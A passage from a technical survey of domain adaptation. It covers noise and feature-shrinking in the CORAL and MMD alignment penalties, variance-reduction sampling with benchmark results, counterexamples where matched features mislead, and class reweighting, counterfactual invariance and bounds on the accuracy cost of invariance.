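Suppose the two domains are identical, with 512 independent features of variance 1 (ResNet-18, a small image network, ends in 512 features). With 32 examples per domain, each batch mean has variance 1/32 in each feature, so the difference between the two batch means has variance 1/16. Summed over 512 features, the squared distance between the batch means averages 32, although the true distance is 0. A real difference between the domain means of a quarter of a standard deviation in every feature would add the same amount.

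This estimate is also quite stable, so it can easily pass for a real difference. Napoli and White (2025), in *Variance Matters*, give the variance of the plug-in estimate when the batch means are normally distributed:

$$\mathrm{Var}=2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T)^2\big]+4\,D^\top(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T)D,$$

where Σ_S and Σ_T are the covariance matrices of the two batch means. In the example this is 2 × 512 × (1/16)² = 4, a standard deviation of 2, so nearly every batch gives a value between 28 and 36.

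The error equals the total variance of the source and target features divided by the batch size, so minimising it bunches the features together, as with the biased MMD estimate. An unbiased estimate removes this effect but is still noisy, with a standard deviation of about 2 in the example.

Noise also obscures real differences. If the mean of one of the 512 features differs by 0.5 between the domains, D has a length of 0.5, while the noise in D̂ has a typical length of 5.7. The penalty moves source and target features along D̂, so any single update mostly follows the noise. Larger batches reduce the noise slowly. With 128 examples per domain, its typical length is 2.8, still more than five times the length of D.

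### Escape by shrinking

Even when the CORAL loss is estimated perfectly, the encoder can lower it simply by shrinking its features. Multiplying every feature by s multiplies the loss by s⁴, so s = 0.1 makes it 10,000 times smaller. If the head divides its weights by s, every prediction stays the same. Gradient descent readily shrinks the features because this lowers the penalty whenever it is above zero, and the rescaled head keeps the task loss unchanged.

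If the feature means differ between domains, squared MMD with a fixed bandwidth σ falls more slowly, roughly as s² once the features are small compared with σ. Shrinking the features affects DANN less, because the discriminator can rescale its weights to compensate, just as the head does.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits the shrinking because the head's weights have to grow. Suppose the objective includes λLs⁴ for the CORAL loss and βW/s² for weight decay on the head, where L and W are the values at s = 1. The sum is lowest at

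$$s=\left(\frac{\beta W}{2\lambda L}\right)^{1/6}.$$

Making λ 64 times larger then halves the feature scale s. The factor s⁴ falls by a factor of 16, so the effective strength of the penalty rises only fourfold. A sweep over a wide range of λ may therefore cover a much narrower range of effective strengths.

A more direct remedy is to normalise the features before computing the penalty, but not every normalisation works. Scaling each feature vector to unit length fails because the encoder can first add the same large vector to all the features, so that they point in nearly the same direction. The differences between the scaled features are then tiny, but a head with large weights can still use them.

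Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over both domains together works better, because it cancels any change in the feature's scale but preserves differences between the domains. A mismatch could still go undetected if the encoder made all its features near-copies of one signal that is the same in both domains. Whitening with the pooled covariance matrix prevents this too, since it cancels every invertible linear change of the features, but it needs more examples than features. With 512 features and 32 examples per domain, one would have to estimate the covariance over many batches.

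Normalising each domain separately, rather than both together, makes their means and variances equal, so it is itself a form of alignment and leaves CORAL only the correlations to compare. Batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks, normalises the domains together if source and target examples share a batch, and separately if they are in different batches.

### Reducing the noise

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Andrea Napoli and Paul White at the University of Southampton published methods for reducing noise in the batch estimates of MMD and CORAL. The methods leave the network and the form of the penalty unchanged, and differ in how they choose or weight the examples in each batch.

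Stratified sampling, from *Variance Matters*, groups each domain's examples into one cluster per place in the batch, then draws one example from each cluster and weights it by the cluster's size. Every batch then covers the whole range of features. In a test on 1,000 whale recordings with batches of 256, the variance of the estimated mean embedding fell about 50-fold. Reordering, by Napoli and White, starts from the same clusters but plans 100 batches at once, swapping examples between batches until each batch's loss is close to the full dataset's loss. In a two-dimensional simulation, the variance was up to 10,000 times lower than with random batches.

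Napoli's paired sampling matches each source example with a target example so that the errors they introduce nearly cancel. It then joins the pairs into groups of four that always enter a batch together. All these methods need the full dataset in advance. *Online Variance Reduction for Domain Adaptation on Streaming Data* (Napoli, 2026) instead keeps moving averages of the mean embeddings or covariances and reweights each new batch to match them.

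The studies share one design, built on DomainBed. Spawrious and Office-Home test image classification with a pretrained ResNet-18. Humpbacks tests detection of humpback whale calls in underwater recordings from four monitoring programmes. For each method, the researchers tried ten random settings of the hyperparameters, including λ and batch sizes from 8 to 128, and chose among them by accuracy on the training domains. They repeated everything five times. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent.

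| Method | Spawrious | Office-Home | Humpbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6 | 45.1 | 84.2 |
| DANN | 67.5 | 42.9 | 72.6 |
| CDAN | 69.1 | 43.7 | 75.4 |
| CDAN with SDAT | 69.6 | 45.6 | 71.8 |
| CDAN with ELS | 70.6 | 43.0 | 75.8 |
| CORAL, random batches | 62.5 | 47.5 | 85.3 |
| CORAL, stratified | 67.7 | 49.3 | 88.3 |
| CORAL, reordered | 70.5 | 51.1 | 90.9 |
| CORAL, paired | 70.2 | 52.7 | 91.0 |
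| CORAL, reweighted | 68.0 | 49.3 | 93.0 |
| CORAL, paired and reweighted | 72.6 | 52.1 | 92.4 |
| MMD, random batches | 64.4 | 45.5 | 87.7 |
| MMD, stratified | 71.6 | 45.7 | 92.0 |
| MMD, reordered | 76.1 | 46.4 | 91.8 |
| MMD, paired | 73.7 | 46.3 | 92.1 |
| MMD, reweighted | 65.2 | 46.8 | 92.7 |
| MMD, paired and reweighted | 67.5 | 47.2 | 92.3 |

CORAL improves on all three benchmarks with every method. On Spawrious, paired sampling raises its accuracy from 62.5% to 70.2%, above DANN's 67.5%. A control in *Variance Matters* supports the explanation that noise in the penalty had been limiting accuracy. Stratified sampling left ERM, which has no penalty, at 58.6% on Spawrious and did not change it significantly on the other benchmarks. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, stratified sampling raised CORAL from 93.1% to 94.6% and MMD from 94.5% to 95.2%, while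 ERM moved only from 91.6% to 91.8%.

With stratified sampling, the final MMD and CORAL losses on new examples were about the same as with random batches, and both were two to three orders of magnitude below those of ERM. Napoli and White conclude that the main benefit of stratified sampling is steadier training. Losses this small don't prove that the features match, though, because shrinking the features to between a fifth and a third of their size would lower the CORAL loss by about as much.

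Reducing noise does not always improve accuracy. None of the methods improves MMD on Office-Home by more than 1.7 points, so noise was probably not its main problem there. In simulations, reweighting reduces variance less than pairing does, yet it gives the best results on Humpbacks, though it barely improves MMD on Spawrious. Napoli notes that accuracy depends heavily on which hyperparameters the selection procedure picks. The uncertainty on individual splits can also be very large, such as 67.5 ± 13.0 for MMD with paired sampling on the hardest Spawrious split. Small gaps between the samplers are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

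The better samplers also take longer. On Spawrious, an average training run took 393 seconds with random batches, 756 with reweighting, 1,329 with pairing and 3,900 with reordering. Pairing is the best compromise for CORAL because it takes about a third as long as reordering, matches or beats it on two benchmarks and comes within 0.3 points of it on the other.

The adversarial methods do badly on Humpbacks, where DANN is almost 12 points below ERM. SDAT lowers CDAN's accuracy further, and ELS barely changes it. All the networks were trained with Adam, which Acuna et al. and Rangwani et al. found unsuitable for adversarial training. A different optimiser might have narrowed the gap.

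On the one Spawrious split where ERM beats both CORAL and DANN, reducing noise in the estimates does not help. Paired sampling lowers CORAL's accuracy there from 58.4% to 53.7%, and none of the ten lower-noise versions of CORAL and MMD in the table beats ERM. If noisy estimates had caused the failure, better estimates should have reduced it. More likely, matching the feature distributions on this split does not make the predictions correct.

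## When matched features still give wrong predictions

The case for an alignment penalty rests on a short argument:

1. The head makes few errors on the source.
2. The features have the same distribution in both domains.
3. Any given feature vector has the same probability of each label in both domains.
4. So the head makes few errors on the target.

If the features have the same distribution in both domains and the labels depend on them in the same way, every head has the same error rate in both. During training, the designer can measure the source error and can check whether the feature distributions match, though only as finely as the critics allow. But checking whether the labels depend on the features in the same way requires target labels, which the designer does not have.

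The argument for matching features requires the label to depend on the features in the same way in both domains. Covariate shift ensures this only for the input, and an encoder can break it for the features.

### A counterexample with perfect alignment

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 therefore classifies every input correctly in both domains. The two classes are equally likely in each domain, so there is no label shift.

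Now take the encoder

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0.\end{cases}$$

It makes the features uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so every alignment penalty is as low as it can be. But the label is now 1 above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Whatever a head predicts at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every head

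$$\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)=1.$$

A head with 2% source error has 98% target error, and training it further on the source increases the target error. The encoder has raised J* in the Ben-David bound from 0 to 1.

Another encoder, which also maps source inputs to x + 1 but maps target inputs to 2 − x, predicts every label correctly. Target inputs below 3/2 then land above 1/2, where the source examples also have label 1. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1, so the task loss and every alignment penalty are the same for both encoders. Other factors, such as the architecture and the initial weights, determine which encoder training finds. With images, these factors often help training find an encoder that matches the right classes, probably because a digit on a photographic background still looks more like the same digit than like any other.

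### A bound that includes the labelling rules

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound without J*. Let f_S(z) and f_T(z) be the probabilities of label 1 at the feature vector z in the two domains. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d_{\tilde H}(S,T)+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\;\mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

The divergence d is the largest difference between the domains in how often two heads from H disagree by more than some threshold. The last term measures how much the labelling rules differ, so the bound has a term for each premise of the argument. In the counterexample, d is 0 and the last term is 1, so the bound equals the target error, 1, for a head that is perfect on the source.

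The bound is also exact for the rule "light means pneumonia" at the conditional-shift hospital from the earlier table. The source error is 0.2, the divergence is 0, and the labelling rules differ by 0.6 at each brightness, so the bound is 0.8, while the Ben-David bound is 1.2. At the covariate-shift hospital, the labelling term is zero and the new bound is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 before.

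If covariate shift holds for the features, low source error and matching features are enough for low target error. But the labelling term is as hard to measure as J*, because both require target labels. It also changes as the encoder trains.

### What the encoder discards

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain how an encoder can break covariate shift. If it maps several inputs to the same point z, the label probability at z is an average over those inputs, weighted by how common each one is in that domain:

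$$p_T(y\mid z)=\frac{\sum_{x:\,g(x)=z}p(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)}{\sum_{x:\,g(x)=z}p_T(x)}.$$

Suppose that at both a source and a target hospital, 90% of scans with a dense shadow and 10% of scans without one show pneumonia. An encoder maps both kinds of scan to the same point. If 80% of the source scans at that point have the shadow, the probability of pneumonia there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If only 20% of the target scans at that point have it, the probability for target scans is 26%. An alignment penalty encourages this merging because the shadow is more common at one hospital than at the other.

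An invertible encoder never merges inputs, so it preserves the label probabilities, but it cannot make domains overlap if their inputs do not. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping the encoder nearly invertible by also training it so that the input can be reconstructed from its output. They only conjecture that this reduces the error from lost information.

Another of their examples shows that it can be impossible to tell from the available data what to discard. Each input has two measurements between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 whenever the second is positive. The two measurements always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The encoder may keep only one. Each measurement on its own is uniform in both domains, so alignment is perfect either way, and either one predicts the source labels perfectly. A head that uses the second measurement is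 also perfect on the target, while a head that uses the first is wrong on every target example. Without a further assumption, no algorithm can determine which measurement to keep using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

Bouvier and colleagues show why removing information moves two terms of the Ben-David bound in opposite directions. Let φ and ψ be two encoders such that every classifier one can build on φ's features can also be built on ψ's. Then

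$$d(\varphi)\le d(\psi)\qquad\text{but}\qquad J^*(\varphi)\ge J^*(\psi).$$

Discarding information can reduce the set of candidate heads. The divergence is a maximum over pairs of heads, so it then falls or stays the same, while J*, a minimum over heads, rises or stays the same. The bound therefore improves only if the divergence falls by more than J* rises, which cannot be confirmed from unlabelled target data.

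The team also trained an encoder to minimise J* directly on an Office-31 task, using the target labels. The classes formed well-separated clusters, but source and target images stayed apart within each cluster. Evidently, a head can do well on both domains without invariant features.

In *Domain Adaptation with Invariant Representation Learning*, Stojanov, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that a single fixed encoder may be unsuitable when the domains overlap, so they give the encoder the domain as an extra input. To keep useful information about the label, they assume that the causal mechanisms behind the data change as little as possible between domains.

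### Coverage instead of equality

Matching distributions is also more than transfer requires. If the label depends on the features in the same way in both domains, it is enough for the source to cover every region where target features occur. One can then correct for different frequencies by weighting the source examples. Johansson and colleagues build this into a bound:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(Z)\,\ell(h(Z),Y)\big]+M\,d_{\text{supp}}+\eta.$$

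The weight w is the ratio of target density to source density wherever the source density is above a chosen threshold, and 1 elsewhere. M is the largest possible loss, d_supp is the excess of target over source probability in regions where the source is too sparse, and η is the extra target error caused by merging inputs. Unlabelled features are enough to estimate w and d_supp, but not η.

MMD can rank pairs of domains in the wrong order by this standard. In one pair from the paper, the source covers the whole target, and d_supp is 0. In another, part of the target lies outside the source, and d_supp is 0.33. Transfer is harder for the second pair, yet its MMD with a Gaussian kernel is smaller.

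Johansson and colleagues tested DANN on a case with full coverage, using MNIST with all ten digits as the source and MNIST with some digits removed as the target. Training on the source alone should do well here, but DANN's target error grew steadily as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone. They then froze DANN's encoder and trained a new head on target labels, and this head did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. The features still separated the target's digits from one another, so the errors came from how DANN matched them to the source's digits.

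Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, turn the idea of coverage into a penalty. They give the example of a source with 50% cats and 50% dogs and a target with 75% cats and 25% dogs. If the features match exactly and the head is perfect on the source, it labels half of the target images as cats, so it is wrong on at least 25% of them. Their relaxed penalty is zero whenever

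$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\le 1+\beta\quad\text{for every } z.$$

Cats are 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source, so β = 0.5 still allows a perfect classifier. The condition is one-sided, since it allows source features where the target has none, but not the reverse.

Relaxed alignment needs no target labels, but the designer has to choose β without knowing the target's class proportions. The original problem returns if β is too small, and a large β weakens the bound on target error by adding a term of up to β times the source error. In the team's experiments on synthetic and real data, relaxed penalties improved target accuracy when class proportions differed and performed about as well as standard ones otherwise.

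The relaxed penalty does not rule out pairing the wrong classes. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so the penalty is zero at any β. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and get a guarantee only by assuming that the encoder's output changes gradually with its input and that the data form connected regions that separate the classes.

### Conditioning on the predicted class

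A more direct response is to match features within each class. This is a different aim from matching them overall, and under label shift the two are incompatible. Let p₁ and p₀ be the feature densities within two classes, the same in both domains, and let π_S and π_T be the proportions of class 1. Then

$$p_S(z)-p_T(z)=(\pi_S-\pi_T)\big(p_1(z)-p_0(z)\big).$$

If the proportions differ, the overall distributions match only when p₁ = p₀, in which case the features contain no information about the class. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove the general version for any number of classes.

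*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the head's predictions to match features within classes without target labels. Its method, CDAN, multiplies every feature by every predicted class probability and gives the products to the discriminator. If the features are (2, 1) and the predicted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the discriminator receives (1.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). When the predictions are confident, each class gets its own block of inputs, so the discriminator can compare source and target examples of the same class.

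With 2,048 features and 31 classes, there are 63,488 products. CDAN approximates the products with random projections when there are more than 4,096. A variant, CDAN+E, weights each example by 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction. The weight is 2 for a completely confident prediction and about 1.03 when all 31 classes are equally likely.

CDAN therefore assumes that predictions on the target are mostly right. As with JAN, conditioning can help only while the features match imperfectly. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample the features match exactly, so CDAN's penalty is already as low as possible.

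In practice, CDAN improves considerably on DANN. Bouvier and colleagues report an average accuracy on Office-31 of 82.2% for DANN, 86.6% for CDAN and 87.7% for CDAN+E. They then created a strong label shift by duplicating the source images in about half of the classes five times. DANN's accuracy fell to 67.8%, below the 78.3% of a network with no adaptation, while CDAN scored about 81.6%. But CDAN also fails when the shift is severe enough. With MNIST as the source and USPS, another set of handwritten digits, as the target, they kept only 5% of the source images of the lower digits. DANN scored 34.5% and CDAN 32.0%.

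CDAN remains in use. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses it because matching overall distributions may not be enough when the data has several clusters. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) uses it to adapt a sound classifier to new recording devices.

### Conditioning on the true class

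Domain generalisation doesn't need predicted labels, because every training domain has real ones. CDANN (2018), a relative of DANN, trains its discriminators to identify the domain within each class. Per-class MMD also matches features within each class, but it uses no discriminator and instead adds up a separate MMD for each class. Both methods assume that features that match within classes across the training domains will also match in the unseen domain.

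When the target has no labels, per-class MMD has to use predicted ones, so it can reinforce the head's mistakes, as JAN can. Small batches are also a problem because the unbiased MMD estimate needs at least two examples of a class from each domain. With 31 classes and a batch of 32 examples per domain, a typical class has only one.

Matching within classes still leaves the class proportions uncorrected. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, point out that most work on domain generalisation assumes that these stay fixed. They bound the error in an unseen domain by the training error plus two terms:

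$$\sum_c|\pi_T(c)-\pi_S(c)|\,R_S(c)\;+\;L\sum_c\pi_T(c)\,W\big(P_S(Z|c),P_T(Z|c)\big).$$

Here S is the pooled training domains, R_S(c) is the average loss on class c, W is the Wasserstein distance, and L is the limit on how quickly the loss can change with the features. If the error rate is 5% on a common class and 30% on a rare one, and the rare class grows from 10% to 30% of cases, the first term is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.07. The overall error rate actually rises by 0.05, from 7.5% to 12.5%, even if the features within each class are perfectly invariant.

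Yeom and colleagues' own method, RC-Align, uses a loss that pulls each example's features towards the average for its class in other domains. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on standard benchmarks and on ones with many rare classes, but their theoretical case for the loss is weak. They prove that the Wasserstein term is at most the sum of the loss, the diameter of the feature space and one other quantity. A Wasserstein distance can never exceed that diameter, so the inequality would hold whatever the loss was.

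### Reweighting the source classes

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, correct the class proportions without target labels. They assume generalised label shift, which means that the features have conditional invariance although the inputs may not. A cat may look different in a photo and a drawing, as long as the encoder gives both the same distribution of features. They weight each source class y by

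$$w_y=\frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}$$

and align the target with the weighted source. Luo and Ren prove that conditional invariance with the right weights makes the joint distributions of features and labels equal, which no encoder can achieve alone under label shift.

The weights come from the head's mistakes on the source. Let C be the matrix of how often the head predicts each class for each true class on the source, and μ the frequencies of its predictions on the target. Under generalised label shift, μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ if C is invertible. For the label-shift hospital and the rule "light means pneumonia",

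$$\begin{pmatrix}0.32\\0.68\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{pneumonia}}\\w_{\text{healthy}}\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives weights of 0.4 and 1.6. These are correct, since pneumonia falls from 50% to 20% of scans and healthy scans rise from 50% to 80%.

The result depends entirely on the assumption. At the covariate-shift hospital, 20% of scans are light, and the same calculation gives weights of 0 and 2. These weights imply that no patient there has pneumonia, but 32% do. The weighted source still matches the target's 20% of light scans exactly, so the error doesn't show up in the penalty.

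Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment produces conditional invariance if each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same in both domains. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample violates this condition because the classes are separate within each domain but swap regions between domains. The condition is a stronger form of the assumption that labels depend on features in the same way in both domains.

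To test the method, the team kept only 30% of the source examples in half of the classes. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with the digit figures averaged over both directions between MNIST and USPS.

| Method | Digits | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| DANN | 83.2 | 52.9 |
| DANN, estimated weights | 92.5 | 60.2 |
| DANN, true weights | 94.5 | 62.1 |
| CDAN | 88.2 | 60.2 |
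| CDAN, estimated weights | 93.2 | 65.8 |
| CDAN, true weights | 94.8 | 66.9 |

The estimated weights achieve most of the gain from using the true weights. On the digits, applying the true weights only to DANN's adversarial loss gave 94.4% accuracy, while applying a class-balancing weight only to its task loss gave 84.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from correcting the alignment. Across 100 other digit tasks with varying class proportions, weighting improved DANN every time and CDAN 94 times, with larger gains when the proportions differed more. On the original datasets, where classes are more balanced, weighting added only 1.2 to 2.7 points to DANN and 0.1 to 1.1 points to CDAN. All these figures are based on the best test accuracy reached during training, which a designer without target labels could not identify.

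Bouvier and colleagues weight feature vectors instead of classes, using a domain discriminator to estimate the density ratio. Their method, RUDA, then uses predicted labels to penalise differences in how labels depend on features. With weights, it reached 78.7% on the digit task where DANN and CDAN scored below 35%. On the original Office-31, however, weighting lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 86.6%. When the shift is small, noise in the weights can evidently reduce accuracy more than the correction improves it.

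### Which invariance to enforce

These methods mostly aim for conditional invariance, but *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right kind of invariance depends on how the data arose. The paper considers an attribute A that should not affect predictions, such as the genre of a film when a model predicts a star rating from a review. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output for each example would have been the same had A been different. Nobody observes the same review written about a film of another genre, so the paper derives conditions that such a predictor must satisfy in observed data.

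| How the data arose | Example | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | A reviewer's star rating shapes the review; A is the film's genre | Conditional invariance |
| The text causes the label, and A and the label share a common cause | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; A is its sentiment, and product type affects both | Marginal invariance |
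| The text causes the label, and A and the label affect which examples enter the dataset | The same votes, but the dataset leaves out many unhelpful positive reviews | Conditional invariance |

To see why, consider the part of the text that A does not affect. When the label causes the text, this part depends on the label. If high ratings are more common for comedies, it will differ between genres overall, but not among reviews with the same rating. When the text causes the label, this part is independent of A as long as the link between A and the label comes only from a common cause. Among reviews with the same label, however, the two become correlated. If a review got many helpful votes despite being poorly written, for example, something else probably raised its votes, such as its product type, and that also affects sentiment. (The last row of the table also assumes that the rest of the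 text adds nothing about the label once A and the unaffected part are known.)

Pneumonia causes the shadow on a chest X-ray, so the first row applies to a model trained on scans from several hospitals. A perfect pneumonia detector would give a positive result far more often on Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai scans than on their NIH scans, where pneumonia was much rarer. This detector satisfies conditional invariance, but a marginal penalty would push the model away from it.

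Veitch and colleagues warn against treating A as a domain label in general. Their method needs only one training domain, in which all values of A occur, and protects against changes in the association between A and the label. When the label causes the text and shares an observed common cause with A, a domain variable that affects that cause leads to the same conditional criterion, but they call this essentially a coincidence. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) considers several domains and derives conditions under which different methods find the invariant part of the data.

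The team tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, with an MMD penalty on its predictions. In one experiment, the label was a clothing review's score, and the team altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a signal correlated with that score. Reversing the signal in test reviews changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. A strong marginal penalty could also make predictions stable, but only with very low accuracy.

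Another experiment used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute. When the label was whether readers found the review helpful, the marginal penalty made accuracy more robust to changes in the association between sentiment and label. The conditional penalty had this effect when the label was the product's category, which influences the text. Both penalties lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training set, where the association helped prediction. With product category as the label, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives than training with no penalty did.

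## How much accuracy invariance must cost: lower bounds and frontiers

When class proportions differ between domains, making the features' overall distribution the same in each domain must reduce accuracy, however good the encoder is. A short argument gives the smallest possible reduction.

### The class-rate bound

Suppose that 50% of the source hospital's scans and 90% of the target's show pneumonia, and that the features have exactly the same distribution in both. A head's predictions depend only on the features, so it predicts pneumonia at the same rate r in both hospitals. Any gap between the predicted rate and the true rate means errors. If a head predicts pneumonia for 70% of scans and only 50% have it, for example, at least 20% of scans are false alarms. With π_S and π_T for the true rates,

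$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|\pi_S-r|+|\pi_T-r|\;\ge\;|\pi_S-\pi_T|.$$

The joint error in the example is therefore at least 40%. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound for groups of people rather than hospitals.

The rate r determines which hospital's scans the head misclassifies. As in Wu and colleagues' example of cats and dogs, a head that is perfect on the source makes all its errors on the target, where it is wrong on at least 40% of scans. A head with r = 0.9 could be perfect on the target and wrong on 40% of source scans, but training on source labels pushes r towards 0.5.

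The bound cannot be improved, because an encoder can reach it. If the input reveals both the hospital and the diagnosis, the encoder can sort each hospital's scans into three groups:

| Group | Share of scans in each hospital | Source scans in the group | Target scans in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| b | 10% | Healthy | Healthy |
| c | 40% | Healthy | Pneumonia |

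If the feature is the group, its distribution is the same in both hospitals. The head can predict every label in groups a and b correctly, but any prediction it makes for group c is right in one hospital and wrong in the other, so the joint error is exactly 40%.

The argument does not assume that the domains share an encoder, so giving each domain its own does not avoid the loss of accuracy. Reweighting the source classes avoids this loss because it changes the class proportions that the features have to match.

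The bound can also be too low to matter. In the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000. With features that carry no information about sex, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.197. But in Zhao and Gordon's network they added up to 0.275 with no penalty, so the bound alone does not show that the network would lose accuracy by becoming invariant. The minimum pooled error is lower still, at 0.064, because women make up 32.7% of the records and the bound allows all the errors to be on women.

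### When the features match only partly

Let V be the total variation distance between the feature distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of feature values. The predicted rates can then differ by at most V, so

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|\pi_S-\pi_T|-V.$$

The best possible discriminator has an error rate of (1 − V)/2. In the example, the bound falls to zero only if V is at least 0.4, so a head can be perfect in both hospitals only if this discriminator can identify the hospital from the features at least 70% of the time. A trained discriminator may miss some differences, so using its error rate to estimate V can make the lower bound on error look higher than it is.

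For the same reason, a weak penalty can reach zero without loss of accuracy. Suppose an encoder maps healthy source scans to 0 and source pneumonia to 1, but healthy target scans to −1 and target pneumonia to 2/3. With the class rates above, the feature has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 in both hospitals, so the CORAL penalty is zero even if it also compares means. The rule "above 0.5 means pneumonia" still classifies every scan correctly. A nonlinear discriminator could easily distinguish the hospitals, and a penalty based on it would push the encoder towards features that reduce accuracy.

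### The Jensen-Shannon bound

In the 2019 paper that gives the counterexample with perfect alignment, Zhao and colleagues also derive a bound from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which DANN's encoder minimises when the discriminator is optimal. The divergence divided by log 2 ranges from 0 to 1, and the square root of this ratio, d, satisfies the triangle inequality. The proof has four steps.

1. Applying the same head to both feature distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart (the data processing inequality), so the predictions Ŷ satisfy d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d(Z_S, Z_T).
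2. By the triangle inequality, d(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d(Ŷ_T, Y_T).
3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance. Between true and predicted labels, that distance is the gap between the true and predicted rates, which is at most the error rate. Hence d(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √ε in each domain.
4. Combining these gives d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T) ≤ √ε_S + √ε_T, and the right-hand side is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)).

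If the labels differ at least as much as the features do, squaring gives

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

For class rates of 50% and 90%, the divergence between the labels is 0.147. With perfectly matched features, the bound is therefore only 7.3%, although the true minimum is 40%.

Most of the looseness in the Jensen-Shannon bound comes from step 3, which replaces a total variation distance with a smaller divergence. When the class rates are close, this divergence is roughly proportional to the square of their difference. With rates of 50% and 60%, the Jensen-Shannon bound is 0.4%, while the class-rate bound is 10%. Step 4 loosens the bound further unless the two error rates are equal. Even when one domain contains only positives and the other only negatives, the Jensen-Shannon bound is 50%, half the true minimum.

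Both bounds can also be zero when the joint error is 1, as in the counterexample, where the class rates are equal. No bound based only on class rates and feature distributions could distinguish that encoder from the one that matches the right classes, because the rates and distributions are the same for both. A bound of zero therefore does not mean that training will avoid a loss, although a positive bound proves that some loss is unavoidable.

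### The feasible region

These bounds give the minimum error for a given degree of invariance. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao and colleagues instead ask which combinations of accuracy and invariance any encoder can reach. They measure accuracy by the mutual information I(Y;Z), the number of bits the features Z provide about the label Y, and invariance by I(A;Z), the number of bits the features provide about the domain A. The best head's cross-entropy loss, in bits, is H(Y) − I(Y;Z), where the entropy H(Y) is the loss of the best constant prediction.

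Each encoder gives one point on a plane with these two quantities as axes, and the reachable points form the feasible region. The region is convex because any two encoders can be combined at random. The combined encoder applies the first to each input with probability u and the second otherwise, and includes the choice in the features so that the head can use it. Both quantities are then weighted averages of the two encoders' values, so every point on the line segment between the two encoders' points is reachable.

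Zhao and colleagues find two corners of the region exactly, assuming that the label and domain are binary and that the input determines both:

- Features with no domain information can hold at most H(Y) − |π_S − π_T|·H(A) bits about the label.
- Features with all the label information must hold at least I(A;Y) bits about the domain.

If the two hospitals in the example supply equal amounts of data, H(A) is 1 bit and H(Y) is 0.88 bits. Perfectly invariant features can hold at most 0.48 bits about the diagnosis. The three-group encoder reaches this limit because the diagnosis is uncertain only in group c, which contains 40% of the scans and has one bit of uncertainty per scan. An encoder that keeps all 0.88 bits about the diagnosis also reveals 0.15 bits about the hospital, because the diagnosis carries information about the hospital. Choosing between these two encoders at random with equal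 probability gives 0.68 bits about the diagnosis and 0.07 about the hospital.

The loss also depends on how much data each hospital supplies. If only 10% comes from the target, invariance loses 0.19 bits instead of 0.4, because the source's label is usually the right guess in group c.

Some encoders may do better than the straight line between the corners, so the line is not necessarily the trade-off frontier. An encoder that falls short of the line is suboptimal, but one that reaches it may be suboptimal too.

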